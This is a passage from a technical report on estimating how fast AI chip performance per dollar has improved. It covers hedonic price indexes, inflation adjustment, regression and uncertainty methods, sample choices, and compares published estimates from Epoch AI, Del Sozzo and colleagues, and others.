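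Byrne and colleagues also tried replacing the SPEC scores with technical features such as clock speed and the number of cores. In the 2015 version, those regressions gave price declines of only 1% to 21% a year after 2004. They rejected these results because they implied that chip quality had hardly improved for a decade. Clock speeds had stopped rising around 2004, but Intel kept making its chips faster in other ways.

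#### The case against it

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, used the same kind of price list and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Flamm, who also co-wrote Del Sozzo and colleagues' GPU study, built an index that included about a dozen features, among them clock speed, cores, cache, memory bandwidth, power use and the chip's basic design. The index fell by 35% a year from 2006 to 2009 but by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014, slightly less than the official index did.

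Flamm argues that the 42% figure probably results from omitted variables. A feature that makes a chip more expensive to produce can affect its price even after accounting for performance. Flamm simulated a market in which the true quality-adjusted price fell by $10. A regression with all the relevant features correctly estimated the $10 fall, but one with only performance estimated a $75 fall. The bias can therefore be large, but its size in the simulation depends on numbers that Flamm chose.

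Flamm also looked for the hidden discounts. If Intel had begun to discount older chips after 2006 without changing its list prices, shop prices should have started to fall further below list prices as chips aged. Data on 163 desktop processors from 2000 to 2010 showed no such change. This is useful evidence, but it covers little of the disputed period, and boxed processors, the kind sold in shops, make up only about 20% of Intel's volume. Large computer makers negotiate their own prices, which are not public.

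When economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics ran their own test with SPEC's single-task score as the only feature, they found a decline of 45% a year, close to the result they were checking. Switching to a SPEC score that gives more credit for multiple cores reduced the decline to 30%. Using both scores and seven technical features reduced it to 9%, and the regression then explained about 96% of the variation in prices instead of 65%. Across all 512 possible combinations of the nine features, the average decline was 14%, and the single-task score alone gave the largest decline.

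The value of b helps explain the 45%. In the agency's version of the single-score regression, b was about 2.9, so a chip that was 10% faster counted as about 32% more valuable. Faster chips also tended to have more cores and cache, and the regression attributed the value of those features to speed, so it counted every later gain in speed at almost three times its size.

The regression behind the 9% figure also has problems. It includes so many overlapping features that the coefficient on single-task speed became negative, as if buyers paid less for faster chips. Flamm points out that such overlap does not necessarily distort the estimated price change, but a list of technical features can still miss improvements in design.

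Data from Adams and Sawyer allow a rough check without a regression. Among Intel chips priced at $200 to $299, the average score on PassMark, another performance test, rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. Scores therefore grew about 11.5% a year, and the price of a unit of performance fell about 10% a year. A 42% annual decline would require scores to grow 72% a year. These data cover a longer period than the disputed estimates and use a different test, so they are not conclusive, but they fit the lower estimates much better. The true decline for 2009–2013 was probably somewhat faster than the official 6% and far slower than 42%.

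The Bureau of Labor Statistics came to a similar view. It has used hedonic estimates for desktop microprocessors since the January 2018 data, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*. The bureau had stopped publishing a separate microprocessor index in 2015, apparently to protect confidential data, so the new estimates feed into broader chip indexes.

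#### Would these methods work for AI chips?

A matched-model index would work badly with the available data on AI chips. Epoch AI's sales analysis holds the price of nearly every chip constant, so an index based on those prices would show almost no decline. Nearly all the measured progress comes from new chips replacing old ones, which a matched-model index leaves out.

A hedonic index is more promising, but it would be hard to estimate because AI chips are few and their features tend to improve together. Even for microprocessors, with 183 observations from two quarters of 2017, Adams and Sawyer's regression estimated a price decline of 2.6% with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Their simulations suggest that a simple hedonic regression is safest for small samples, because more flexible ones give erratic results. Epoch AI's sales analysis covers only 24 chips. A regression on so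 few products could easily attribute the value of extra memory to speed, just as the microprocessor regressions did with the value of extra cores.

### When does inflation adjustment cancel out?

Many calculations give the same answer in real and nominal dollars. If two chips went on sale in the same year, adjusting for inflation multiplies both prices by the same number, so their ratio does not change. The same is true of any ratio of two amounts from one year, such as the share of a company's revenue that it spends on chips. Some models of competition between AI firms depend only on ratios like these, so the choice of deflator does not affect their results.

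Inflation also cancels in a regression on log prices that includes year effects, which are separate constants for each year. Taking logarithms of the conversion formula gives

ln(real price) = ln(nominal price) + ln(index in base year) − ln(index in year of sale)

With an annual index, the last two terms are the same for every chip sold in a given year, so the year effects absorb them. Choosing the CPI, the GDP deflator or no deflator therefore changes the year effects but not the estimated relationship between price and speed. An analyst needs to account for inflation when measuring how fast prices fell, but not when measuring how much more buyers pay for extra memory. With a monthly index, the terms differ slightly within a year, so the year effects absorb them only approximately.

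If a regression uses a straight-line time trend instead of year effects, deflating the prices changes the slope of the trend by roughly the average inflation rate.

The adjustment also matters when a calculation contains a fixed dollar amount. A $100 million budget in 2020 bought about 6,670 A100s at $15,000 each. In 2024 dollars, the budget is $121 million and the price is $18,200, which gives about the same number of chips. But a modeler who takes the price from a series in 2024 dollars and leaves the budget at $100 million will get about 5,500. Fixed costs, revenue thresholds and spending caps can cause the same error.

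Growth rates for spending and speed per dollar also have to be either both nominal or both real. Multiplying growth in nominal spending by growth in speed per real dollar counts inflation twice. With Epoch AI's figures, using the real rate of 49% a year instead of the nominal rate of 45% would overstate the compute a company can buy by about 31% after ten years.

It is easy to mix nominal and real prices when extending a published series. Someone who downloads Our World in Data's figures in 2024 dollars and adds a 2026 chip from Epoch AI's database would be adding a nominal price to a real series. The new chip would look a few percent too expensive, which would slightly lower the growth rate of performance per dollar. It is safer to keep the original nominal prices and sale dates in the file, convert all the prices together at the end, and put the base year in the column name.

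## How is a growth rate estimated from the records?

The standard method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance and calculate the growth rate from its slope. Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that a quantity Y, such as FLOP/s per dollar, grows at a constant rate:

Y = α e^(βt)

Here t is the release date in years, α is the starting level and β determines the growth rate. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β:

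ln Y = ln α + βt

Ordinary least squares regression picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the data points. Writing y for ln Y and bars for averages, its slope is

β = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Annual growth is then e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. Each chip model counts once, no matter how many units the manufacturer sold.

The logarithm also keeps the newest chips from dominating the fit. If two chips are both 10% off the line, their squared errors are equal on a log scale, but on the original scale a chip with 37 times the price-performance of the other would have a squared error 1,369 times as large.

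### A worked example with six chips

The table covers six NVIDIA data-center chips, with release dates from Epoch AI's hardware database. Performance is measured as Total Processing Performance, and prices are in 2025 dollars. The scores for the H20, GB200 and GB300 come from Epoch AI's analysis of chip sales, where the GB300 scores about 37 times as high as the P100. The A100 and H100 scores use their release prices of $15,000 and $34,000.

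| Chip | Release date | Years after P100 | Performance per dollar (P100 = 1) | Natural log | Value on fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016-04-05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| A100 | 2020-05-14 | 4.11 | 6.9 | 1.93 | 4.5 |
| H100 | 2022-09-20 | 6.46 | 11 | 2.40 | 10 |
| H20 | 2023-11-09 | 7.60 | 4.9 | 1.59 | 15 |
| GB200 | 2024-06-02 | 8.16 | 27 | 3.30 | 18 |
| GB300 | 2025-08-22 | 9.38 | 37 | 3.61 | 27 |

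The fitted slope is 0.341, so performance per dollar grows by e^0.341 − 1, or 41% a year, and doubles every 2.0 years.

Small changes to the inputs have small effects on this estimate. Using Epoch AI's estimates of what buyers paid in 2023, $12,000 for the A100 and $30,000 for the H100, lowers growth to 39%. The GB200's release date is also questionable, because the sales data include no GB200 sales before the last quarter of 2024, but moving it to November 2024 lowers growth by less than a percentage point. Rounding every date to the calendar year has a larger effect, raising growth to 44%, mainly because the P100 came out in April and the GB300 in August.

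A simpler method uses only the first and last chips. The GB300's 37-fold gain over 9.38 years is growth of 47% a year, or a doubling time of 1.8 years. Rounding the gap to nine years would shorten the doubling time to 1.7 years. The result depends entirely on which two chips the analyst picks. Comparing the P100 with the H20 in late 2023 would have given growth of only 23% a year and a doubling time of 3.3 years. The method also can't show how uncertain the rate is, because a line always fits two points exactly.

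### How uncertain is the slope?

With more than two chips, the scatter around the line gives a standard error for the slope:

standard error of β = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s measures a chip's typical distance from the line. In the example s is 0.65, so chips typically differ from the line by a factor of about 1.9, and the slope's standard error is 0.085. For a 90% confidence interval with six chips, the analyst multiplies the standard error by 2.13, then adds the result to the slope and subtracts it from the slope. The interval runs from 0.160 to 0.522, which is growth of 17% to 69% a year, or a doubling time between 1.3 and 4.3 years.

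Small samples give wide intervals because the sum under the square root has few terms and the multiplier is larger (for 68 chips it would be only about 1.67). Del Sozzo and colleagues find almost the same growth in 16-bit speed per dollar, 41% a year, but from 68 GPUs. Judging by how closely their line fits, their standard error is probably about 0.014, a sixth of the example's.

Del Sozzo and colleagues convert standard errors with the delta method. Growth and doubling time are both curved functions of β, and the delta method treats each curve as a straight line near the estimate. If σ is the standard error of β, then

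standard error of growth = e^β σ

standard error of doubling time = (ln 2 / β²) σ

For the six chips these are 12 percentage points and 0.51 years. The resulting 90% interval for the doubling time is 0.95 to 3.1 years, compared with 1.3 to 4.3 years above. A doubling time of 0.95 years would mean growth of 107% a year, far above the top of the growth interval, because the straight-line approximation is poor when σ is this large. With 68 or 102 GPUs, using the approximation makes almost no difference, but for a handful of chips it is better to calculate the interval for β and convert its two ends.

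Bootstrap resampling avoids these formulas:

1. Draw six chips at random from the six, allowing repeats, so that some chips appear twice and others not at all.
2. Fit the line to this new sample and record the growth rate.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the recorded rates as the 90% interval.

Epoch AI used 1,000 bootstrap samples in its 2023 hardware study. The bootstrap requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the scatter, but it doesn't correct for having too little data. With six chips, about a third of the samples would leave out the P100 and so include no chip from before 2020.

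Both methods usually treat the chips as independent, but the 102 GPUs in Del Sozzo and colleagues' dataset belong to only 12 generations, and chips of one generation share much of their design. The published intervals are therefore probably too narrow. Resampling whole generations instead of single chips would give a more realistic interval. Quarterly averages aren't independent either, since neighboring quarters contain mostly the same chips at the same prices.

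Wide intervals can also hide differences between trends. In Epoch AI's 2022 price-performance study, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found no significant difference between FP16 and FP32 and concluded that the two had probably improved at similar rates. But they had only 91 GPUs with FP16 speeds and prices, and their 95% interval for the FP16 doubling time, 1.69 to 3.62 years (growth of 21% to 51% a year), is too wide to show that the rates were similar.

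### Dropping one chip

Refitting the line without one chip shows how much the result depends on it.

| Chips in the fit | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 41% | 17% to 69% | 2.0 years |
| Without the H20 | 46% | 37% to 56% | 1.8 years |
| Without the GB300 | 37% | 6% to 76% | 2.2 years |
| Without the P100 | 34% | −13% to 107% | 2.4 years |

The P100 affects the interval most because it is much older than the rest. Without it, the other five chips span only five years, and the interval includes zero growth.

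The H20 fits the line worst, with a third of the price-performance the line predicts. NVIDIA designed it to stay within US limits on exports to China, so its low score reflects export rules rather than a failure of technology. Leaving it out makes sense for an analyst studying what American companies could buy, but not for one studying NVIDIA's whole range or what Chinese companies could buy. It is best to decide before fitting the line, because dropping the H20 makes the result look much more certain.

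### Which chips should the sample include?

| Sample | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All chips | How fast did the typical product improve? |
| Best chip in each period | How fast did the leading product improve? |
| Running minimum price | How fast did the cheapest available computing get cheaper? |
| Chips used in AI | How fast did the chips that AI developers chose improve? |

A sample of all chips is the largest and usually gives the narrowest interval, but an obscure card counts as much in it as one widely used in data centers.

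Studies define the "best" GPUs differently. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu chose the GPUs with the most speed per dollar in each month, 57 in total. Del Sozzo and colleagues chose the fastest GPU of each year, 18 in total, ranked by the average of its FP16, FP32 and FP64 speeds. FP16 speed now dominates this average because it is by far the largest of the three, making up about two thirds of the B300's total. The fastest GPU is rarely the best value. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, annual growth in speed per dollar was 2 to 3 percentage points lower for the fastest GPUs than for all GPUs, because the fastest GPUs' prices rose more quickly.

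A running minimum keeps only chips that set a new record for the lowest price per unit of speed. In the six-chip example, every chip except the H20 set a record, so the running minimum gives the same result as dropping the H20, which is 46% growth with an interval of 37% to 56%. That narrow interval is misleading because each chip in the series must beat every earlier one, so the series can't show a decline and its points are bound to lie closer to a rising line. A price wrongly recorded as too low also stays in the series until a later chip beats it.

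A trend fitted only to record-setting chips can also rest on few data points. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that an earlier AI Impacts estimate for FP16, a doubling time of 1.8 years, differed from theirs because it tracked the best chips over time and used only nine data points.

The choice of which records to include can matter even more for other kinds of prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied the cost of running language models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. For models with freely downloadable parameters, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year when they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. When they included all the downloadable models, it fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year.

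The growth rate in a sample of chips used in AI reflects both hardware progress and changes in which chips developers buy. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's dataset includes 26 GPUs from milestone AI papers. The older ones offered middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best available, so part of the growth in this sample probably came from AI labs moving to better GPUs. The sample is suitable for estimating how much compute past AI projects could afford, but extending its trend into the future assumes that labs can keep choosing better GPUs relative to the rest of the market.

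### What if the missing prices are different?

A price-performance trend can only include chips with known prices, and those chips may not be typical. In Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data, chips with prices tended to be faster than those without, perhaps because more people used them and recorded what they cost.

Like a discount, a difference between the two groups would distort the estimated growth rate only if the difference changed over time.

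To check for this, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu compared the trend in speed for the 1,848 GPUs with the trend for the 470, and the two matched almost exactly. Del Sozzo and colleagues' results allow a similar check. When two regressions cover the same chips, the slope for speed per dollar equals the slope for speed minus the slope for price. For their GPUs with prices, FP16 speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year and price grew 14.8%, so speed must have grown by 1.408 × 1.148 − 1, or 61.6% a year. Speed grew at nearly the same rate, 62.3%, for all 102 GPUs.

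These checks are useful, but they test only speed, and the missing data are prices. Suppose speed grows by 35% a year both for chips with known prices and for chips without. If the known prices rise by 4% a year, speed per dollar grows by 30% a year for the first group. If the unknown prices rise by 15% a year, speed per dollar grows by only 17% a year for the second group, and comparing speeds would not reveal the difference. This could well happen with AI chips, whose prices are often private.

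An analyst can at least estimate how much the missing prices could change the growth rate. They can report the share of chips with a price in each year, then fill in the missing prices twice, once with guesses that make prices rise slowly and once with guesses that make them rise quickly, and refit the line each time. If the two growth rates are close, the missing prices matter little.

### Does Epoch AI's 30% mean cheaper or better?

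A 30% fall in cost per unit of performance is a larger improvement than a 30% gain in performance per dollar, so it matters which of the two a rate describes. If cost per unit of performance falls by a fraction f, performance per dollar rises by 1/(1 − f) − 1. If performance per dollar rises by a fraction g, cost per unit of performance falls by g/(1 + g).

| Statement | Change in cost per unit of speed | Change in speed per dollar | Doubling time |
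|---|---|---|---|
| "Costs fall 30% a year" | −30% | +43% | 1.9 years |
| "Performance per dollar rises 30% a year" | −23% | +30% | 2.6 years |

In two 2026 papers, researchers interpret the same Epoch AI estimate differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it as a 30% annual gain in performance per dollar, while Gundlach and colleagues describe it as a 30% annual fall in the cost of a given level of performance.

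Del Sozzo and colleagues are right that the 30% figure is a yearly improvement in performance per dollar. It comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. Epoch AI's announcement of its hardware database described leading AI chips as "30% more cost-effective with each passing year", and the notes to its chart also describe the result as a rate of improvement in performance per dollar. According to the notes, each price is one eighth of the cost of a server with eight GPUs, adjusted for inflation, so the 30% includes server equipment as well as chips.

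The mistake has a modest effect on Gundlach and colleagues' results. To separate better algorithms from cheaper hardware, they needed to divide the total fall in the cost of running models by the yearly gain in hardware. They multiplied by 0.7, which is the same as dividing by 1.43, when they should have divided by 1.3. For the GPQA-Diamond models with downloadable parameters, the correction raises the estimated contribution of algorithms from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold a year. The corrected 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 7.4, so the error is small compared with the uncertainty. The error would matter more in a ten-year forecast, because growth of 43% a year leads to about 2.6 times as much speed per dollar as growth of 30%.

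Sometimes a source's wording doesn't make clear what its rate means. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite Baily and colleagues' finding that the price of computing speed fell about 24% a year. Taken literally, this is a 32% annual gain in speed per dollar, almost the same as Del Sozzo and colleagues' own 31% for FP32. But Baily and colleagues also found that speed rose 23% a year and prices fell 1%. Those figures imply that speed per dollar rose 1.23/0.99 − 1, or 24%, and that the cost of computing speed fell only about 20%. The 24% could instead be a change in logarithms, which economists often report as a percentage. A logarithmic change of 0.24 would mean a 27% gain in speed per dollar and a 21% fall in cost. When a source reports speed and price separately, recalculating the combined rate is a quick way to find such discrepancies.

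## How fast have AI chips improved per dollar, and why do estimates differ?

Most estimates put growth in computing speed per dollar between 25% and 50% a year, but the full range is 15% to 69%. Some sources report a doubling time, and some report the number of years it takes costs to fall tenfold. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) and others report the annual fall in the price of computing speed. The table converts them all to annual growth in speed per dollar.

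| Study | Chips | Years | Number format | Dollars | Weighting | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group (2018) | 223 GPUs | To 2018 | FP32 | Unclear | Unclear | 59% |
| AI Impacts (2020) | 352 GPUs | 2011–2020 | FP32 | Real | Cheapest in each ten days | 15% |
| Epoch AI (2022) | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Unclear | Each model once | 33% |
| Same study | 26 GPUs used in AI | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Unclear | Each model once | 40% |
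| Same study | 57 best-value GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 | Unclear | Best in each month | 26% |
| Epoch AI (2023) | 33 AI chips | 2010–2023 | FP32 | Real | Each model once | 39% |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Leading data-center chips | To 2024 | FP16 and FP32 | Real | Each model once | 30% |
| Baily and colleagues (2025) | 2 gaming cards | 2007 and 2024 | FP32 | Nominal | Two endpoints | 27% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026) | 68 NVIDIA data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16 | Nominal | Each model once | 41% |
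| Same study | Same 68 GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP32 | Nominal | Each model once | 31% |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) | Data-center GPUs | 2016–2024 | FP16 | Unclear | Each model once | 43% |
| Same study | Same GPUs | 2016–2024 | Shortest available | Unclear | Each model once | 69% |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 24 AI chips | 2023–2025 | TPP | Real | By spending | 49% |

### Estimates from 2018 to 2023

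The Median Group's rate, a doubling every 1.5 years, is the fastest of the FP32 estimates and probably the least reliable. In Epoch AI's 2022 study, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu write that they found problems in the Median Group's estimates and that the group has since corrected them. They don't make clear whether the 1.5-year figure is from before or after the correction.

The slowest rate comes from AI Impacts, which estimates that the resale cost of FP32 speed fell tenfold every 17 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite the same work but give 14.7 years. That figure matches none of AI Impacts' FP32 estimates, which range from 12.5 to 17 years, and it falls outside the 95% confidence interval for the 17-year estimate (16.3 to 18.1 years). It is close to the midpoint between 12.5 and 17, so someone may have averaged the two, or it may come from an earlier version of the page. The 17-year estimate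 is the one to cite, and it implies that performance per dollar grew about 14.5% a year, compared with about 17% for the 14.7-year figure.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all 470 GPUs in their dataset, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) for the 26 GPUs used in AI research and 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) for the best-value GPU of each month. They concluded that about 2.5 years best described the period and considered anything below two years or above three implausible. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report had also assumed 2.5 years.

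A year later, Epoch AI estimated that operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years across 33 AI chips. The 90% interval is 1.6 to 2.9 years, or growth of 27% to 54% a year, which includes most of the other rates in the table. The study measured each chip's total operations per dollar over an assumed two-year life. This assumption doesn't affect the growth rate, because it multiplies every chip's value by the same number.

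The 2023 study's treatment of missing prices could matter more. For chips without a clear launch price, such as TPUs, the researchers started from Google's rental prices on July 3, 2023, and assumed that 40% was profit. Older chips probably rented for less by then than when they were new, so the method may make them look like better value than they were, which would make growth look too slow.

### NVIDIA's data-center chips since 2007

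Del Sozzo and colleagues have the longest series for the kind of chip that AI companies mostly buy. In it, speed per nominal dollar grew by 40.8% a year in FP16, a doubling time of 2.0 years, and by 31.3% a year in FP32, a doubling time of 2.5 years. For programs that can use sparsity, the rates rise to 49.7% in FP16 and 39.6% in FP32. FP64 speed per dollar grew much more slowly on GPUs with few FP64 units, at 4.9% a year, a doubling time of 14 years.

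Launch prices rose by 14.8% a year across the whole range of chips, doubling every five years. For the fastest chip of each year, they rose by 22.7% a year, doubling every 3.4 years. At that rate, the price of the fastest chip would increase about 40-fold in 18 years. Measured in logarithms, higher prices offset 29% of the gain in FP16 speed for the whole range and 39% for the fastest chips.

Flagship prices also follow a much more regular trend. Release date accounts for 97% of the variation in their log prices, compared with 54% across all 68 GPUs. NVIDIA has kept selling cheaper data-center cards alongside its best ones, and prices in the dataset range from $1,300 to $55,000. The flagship trend is therefore a better basis than the 14.8% figure for projecting the price of NVIDIA's next flagship.

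### What did buyers get for their money from 2023 to 2025?

A trend that counts each model once can't show what the average buyer got, because some chips sell in the millions and others hardly at all. Epoch AI's 2026 study combines unit sales, prices and Total Processing Performance (TPP) for 24 chips. For each quarter Q it calculates

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q) / Σ priceᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q)

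where i stands for each chip. The top line is the total computing performance sold in the quarter, and the bottom line is the total amount spent. Dividing one by the other gives the same result as averaging the chips' individual performance per dollar, with each chip weighted by its share of spending:

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ shareᵢ(Q) × TPPᵢ / priceᵢ

In the last quarter of 2025, for example, NVIDIA's GB300 accounted for 53% of spending and scored 2.33, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1. The GB200 accounted for 26% and scored 1.76. Google's TPU v6e had the highest score, 5.88, but only 3% of spending, so it added 0.16 to the average. The average weighted by spending was 2.32. Weighting the six groups of chips in Epoch AI's table equally would have given 2.96.

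The next table shows averages calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, along with the share of spending on the GB200 and GB300, which belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 47% |
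| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | 79% |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all twelve quarterly averages gives growth in performance per dollar of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But growth was uneven. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

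A dollar bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. These twelve quarters are too few to establish a long-run rate, because they contain only one full change of generation, from the H100 and H200 to Blackwell. Even the average rate for these three years depends on the method. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives 40% a year, while comparing all 2023 purchases with all 2025 purchases gives 53%. If average performance per dollar stayed at its late-2025 level through 2026, Epoch AI's method would give 41% a year for the four years. The confidence interval doesn't include these uncertainties, because it reflects only the scatter of the twelve points around the line.

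The rate is less sensitive to the low prices that Epoch AI assigns to chips designed by Google and Amazon, because those chips raise the average in every quarter, early and late. With only the five NVIDIA product lines that Epoch AI's table lists separately, growth is 48% a year.

The number format makes a larger difference. Cutting the GB300's score by 36%, to reflect its 8-bit speed instead of its 4-bit speed, lowers growth from 49% to about 40% a year.

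### Two gaming cards and a 24% fall

Baily and colleagues report that the price of computing speed fell by 24% a year between 2007 and 2024. They calculated this from TechPowerUp data on two NVIDIA gaming cards released in those years, the GeForce 8800 GT and the GeForce RTX 4060.

1. The 8800 GT cost $349 and ran at 0.3 trillion FLOP/s, or $1,163 per trillion.
2. The RTX 4060 cost $299 and ran at 15.1 trillion FLOP/s, or $20 per trillion.
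3. The price of speed therefore fell by a factor of about 59. The natural logarithm of 59 is 4.07, and dividing by 17 years gives 0.24.

The 24% is a change in logarithms, equivalent to 27% annual growth in speed per dollar. Because the source rounds the older card's speed to 0.3, the true rate could be between 26% and 28%. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a peer-reviewed version of the paper by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, repeats the 24% for the same two cards.

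The 27% is fairly close to the 31% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP32, but speed and price contributed to the two rates very differently.

| Chips | Format | Speed | Price | Speed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baily and colleagues, 2 gaming cards | FP32 | +26% | −1% | +27% |
| Epoch AI (2022), 470 GPUs | FP32 | +35% | +2% | +33% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 68 data-center GPUs | FP32 | +51% | +15% | +31% |
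| Same 68 GPUs | FP16 | +62% | +15% | +41% |
| Fastest data-center GPU of each year | FP16 | +69% | +23% | +38% |

Baily and colleagues chose two cards with similar prices, so nearly all the improvement per dollar comes from speed. NVIDIA's data-center chips gained speed about twice as quickly, but each new generation also cost much more than the last.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate is also higher because they count TF32 tensor speeds as FP32 from 2020 onward. Their highest FP32 speed is 1,125 trillion FLOP/s, while Epoch AI lists the 2025 Blackwell Ultra at 80 trillion in true FP32. Spread over 18 years, that 14-fold difference is equivalent to about 16% growth a year. Without the difference, FP32 speed per dollar on data-center chips would have grown at perhaps half the published rate or less. For programs that need true FP32, gaming cards have probably improved considerably faster per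 dollar than data-center chips.

Two cards are weak evidence for a 17-year rate, but Baily and colleagues also plot the price of speed for many NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and consider the pair representative. The 33% estimate from 470 GPUs suggests they are roughly right. Baily and colleagues also point out that FLOP/s figures probably understate progress for AI. For instance, the RTX 4060's figure of 15.1 trillion FLOP/s doesn't include its tensor cores.

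### Which differences matter most?

The best way to measure the effect of a choice is to change only that choice within a study. Each row below compares two versions of one study's data.

| Choice | Study | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 or FP16 | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 31% or 41% |
| FP16 without or with sparsity | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% or 50% |
| FP16 or the shortest available format | *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 43% or 69% |
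| All GPUs or those used in AI | Epoch AI (2022) | 33% or 40% |
| All GPUs or the fastest each year | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% or 38% |
| Resale prices or launch prices | AI Impacts | 15% or 19% |
| To mid-2024 or afterward | Epoch AI (2026) | 6% or about 100% |
| Nominal or real dollars | Epoch AI (2026) | 45% or 49% |

Over long periods, number format affects the estimates most. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, measuring each chip in the shortest format its tensor cores support adds 26 percentage points to the annual rate of improvement, and most of that gain can't continue once formats reach a few bits. Format also determines which chip looks best at any one time. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered the most FP32 speed per dollar, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar in INT4.

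Tensor cores raise the measured rate of improvement even when the format stays at 16 bits. *To Store or To Regenerate?* puts the cost per trillion FLOP/s at $92 for the 2017 V100 and $16 for the 2024 B200. Between those two chips, performance per dollar grew only about 28% a year, while the fitted rate for the whole sample is 43%. The sample seems to include the 2016 P100, which has no tensor cores, so some of the extra growth probably comes from the jump between the P100 and the V100.

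**Chip class.** Epoch AI finds that 16-bit speed has grown by 36% a year across AI hardware, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62% for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. Del Sozzo's team attributes the gap partly to Epoch AI's separate treatment of tensor cores and partly to its wider mix of about 170 devices. The gap in speed per dollar is smaller, with 30% annual growth in Epoch AI's estimate and 41% in Del Sozzo's, because NVIDIA's data-center prices rose quickly.

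Estimates depend on the period they cover, especially when it is short. In AI Impacts' launch-price data, no card released between 2017 and early 2020 beat 2017's lowest price per unit of FP32 performance, so a study of those years alone would have found no progress. AI Impacts found a similar pause from early 2009 to 2011.

Weighting chips by spending seems to change the timing of the improvement more than its average rate. From the H100's release in October 2022 to the GB300's in August 2025, real performance per dollar grew by about 45% a year, compared with 48% in the spending-weighted series for NVIDIA's chips. But spending on a chip lags its release. Epoch AI's hardware database dates the release of the GB200, a Blackwell chip, to June 2024, and Blackwell chips did not account for half of all spending until the second quarter of 2025.

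Adjusting for inflation adds only 1.3 to 1.5 points to growth at these rates for each percentage point of inflation. With consumer prices rising 2.5% a year, Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% becomes 44% in real dollars. Epoch AI's 30% estimate from 2024 uses a producer price index for the data industry instead of the consumer price index. That choice could explain a few points of the gap, but not all of it. Epoch AI's prices also include server equipment, so the 30% depends on how the cost of that equipment changed.

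After allowing for these choices, the estimates for data-center chips in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic are similar. Del Sozzo and colleagues report an improvement of 41% a year in nominal dollars, *To Store or To Regenerate?* reports 43%, and the spending-weighted series gives about 40% with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed. About 40% a year, or a doubling every two years, is a reasonable summary of the past. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three studies take some or all of their prices from Epoch AI, and the long series include the one-time gain from tensor cores.

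### Do short periods hide an acceleration?

Every rate above assumes constant exponential growth. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 blog post, argues that this assumption makes forecasts far too low. It extends a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that plots calculations per second per dollar from 1900 onward. Constant exponential growth would be a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, but the data curve upward, so the doubling time shortens over time. The fitted doubling time for 2023 is 0.93 years.

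From 2023 to 2030, steady growth would make computing about 10 times cheaper, while the author's curve would make it roughly 1,000 times cheaper. The author attributes the difference to the way technologies mature. Each one starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, until another replaces it. A study of GPUs since 2006 covers only one technology, so it would miss the jump to the next. The author adds that at any time in the past century, a forecast that assumed steady growth would have proved too low within a decade.

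Readers of the post raised several objections. The author fitted the curve by eye, and one commenter asked whether there was any theoretical reason to expect that shape. Another, a former chip designer, used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing at different dates to show that progress has slowed:

| Period | Years for a hundredfold improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 6 | 0.9 years |
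| 2003–2012 | 9 | 1.4 years |
| 2012–2023 | 11 | 1.7 years |

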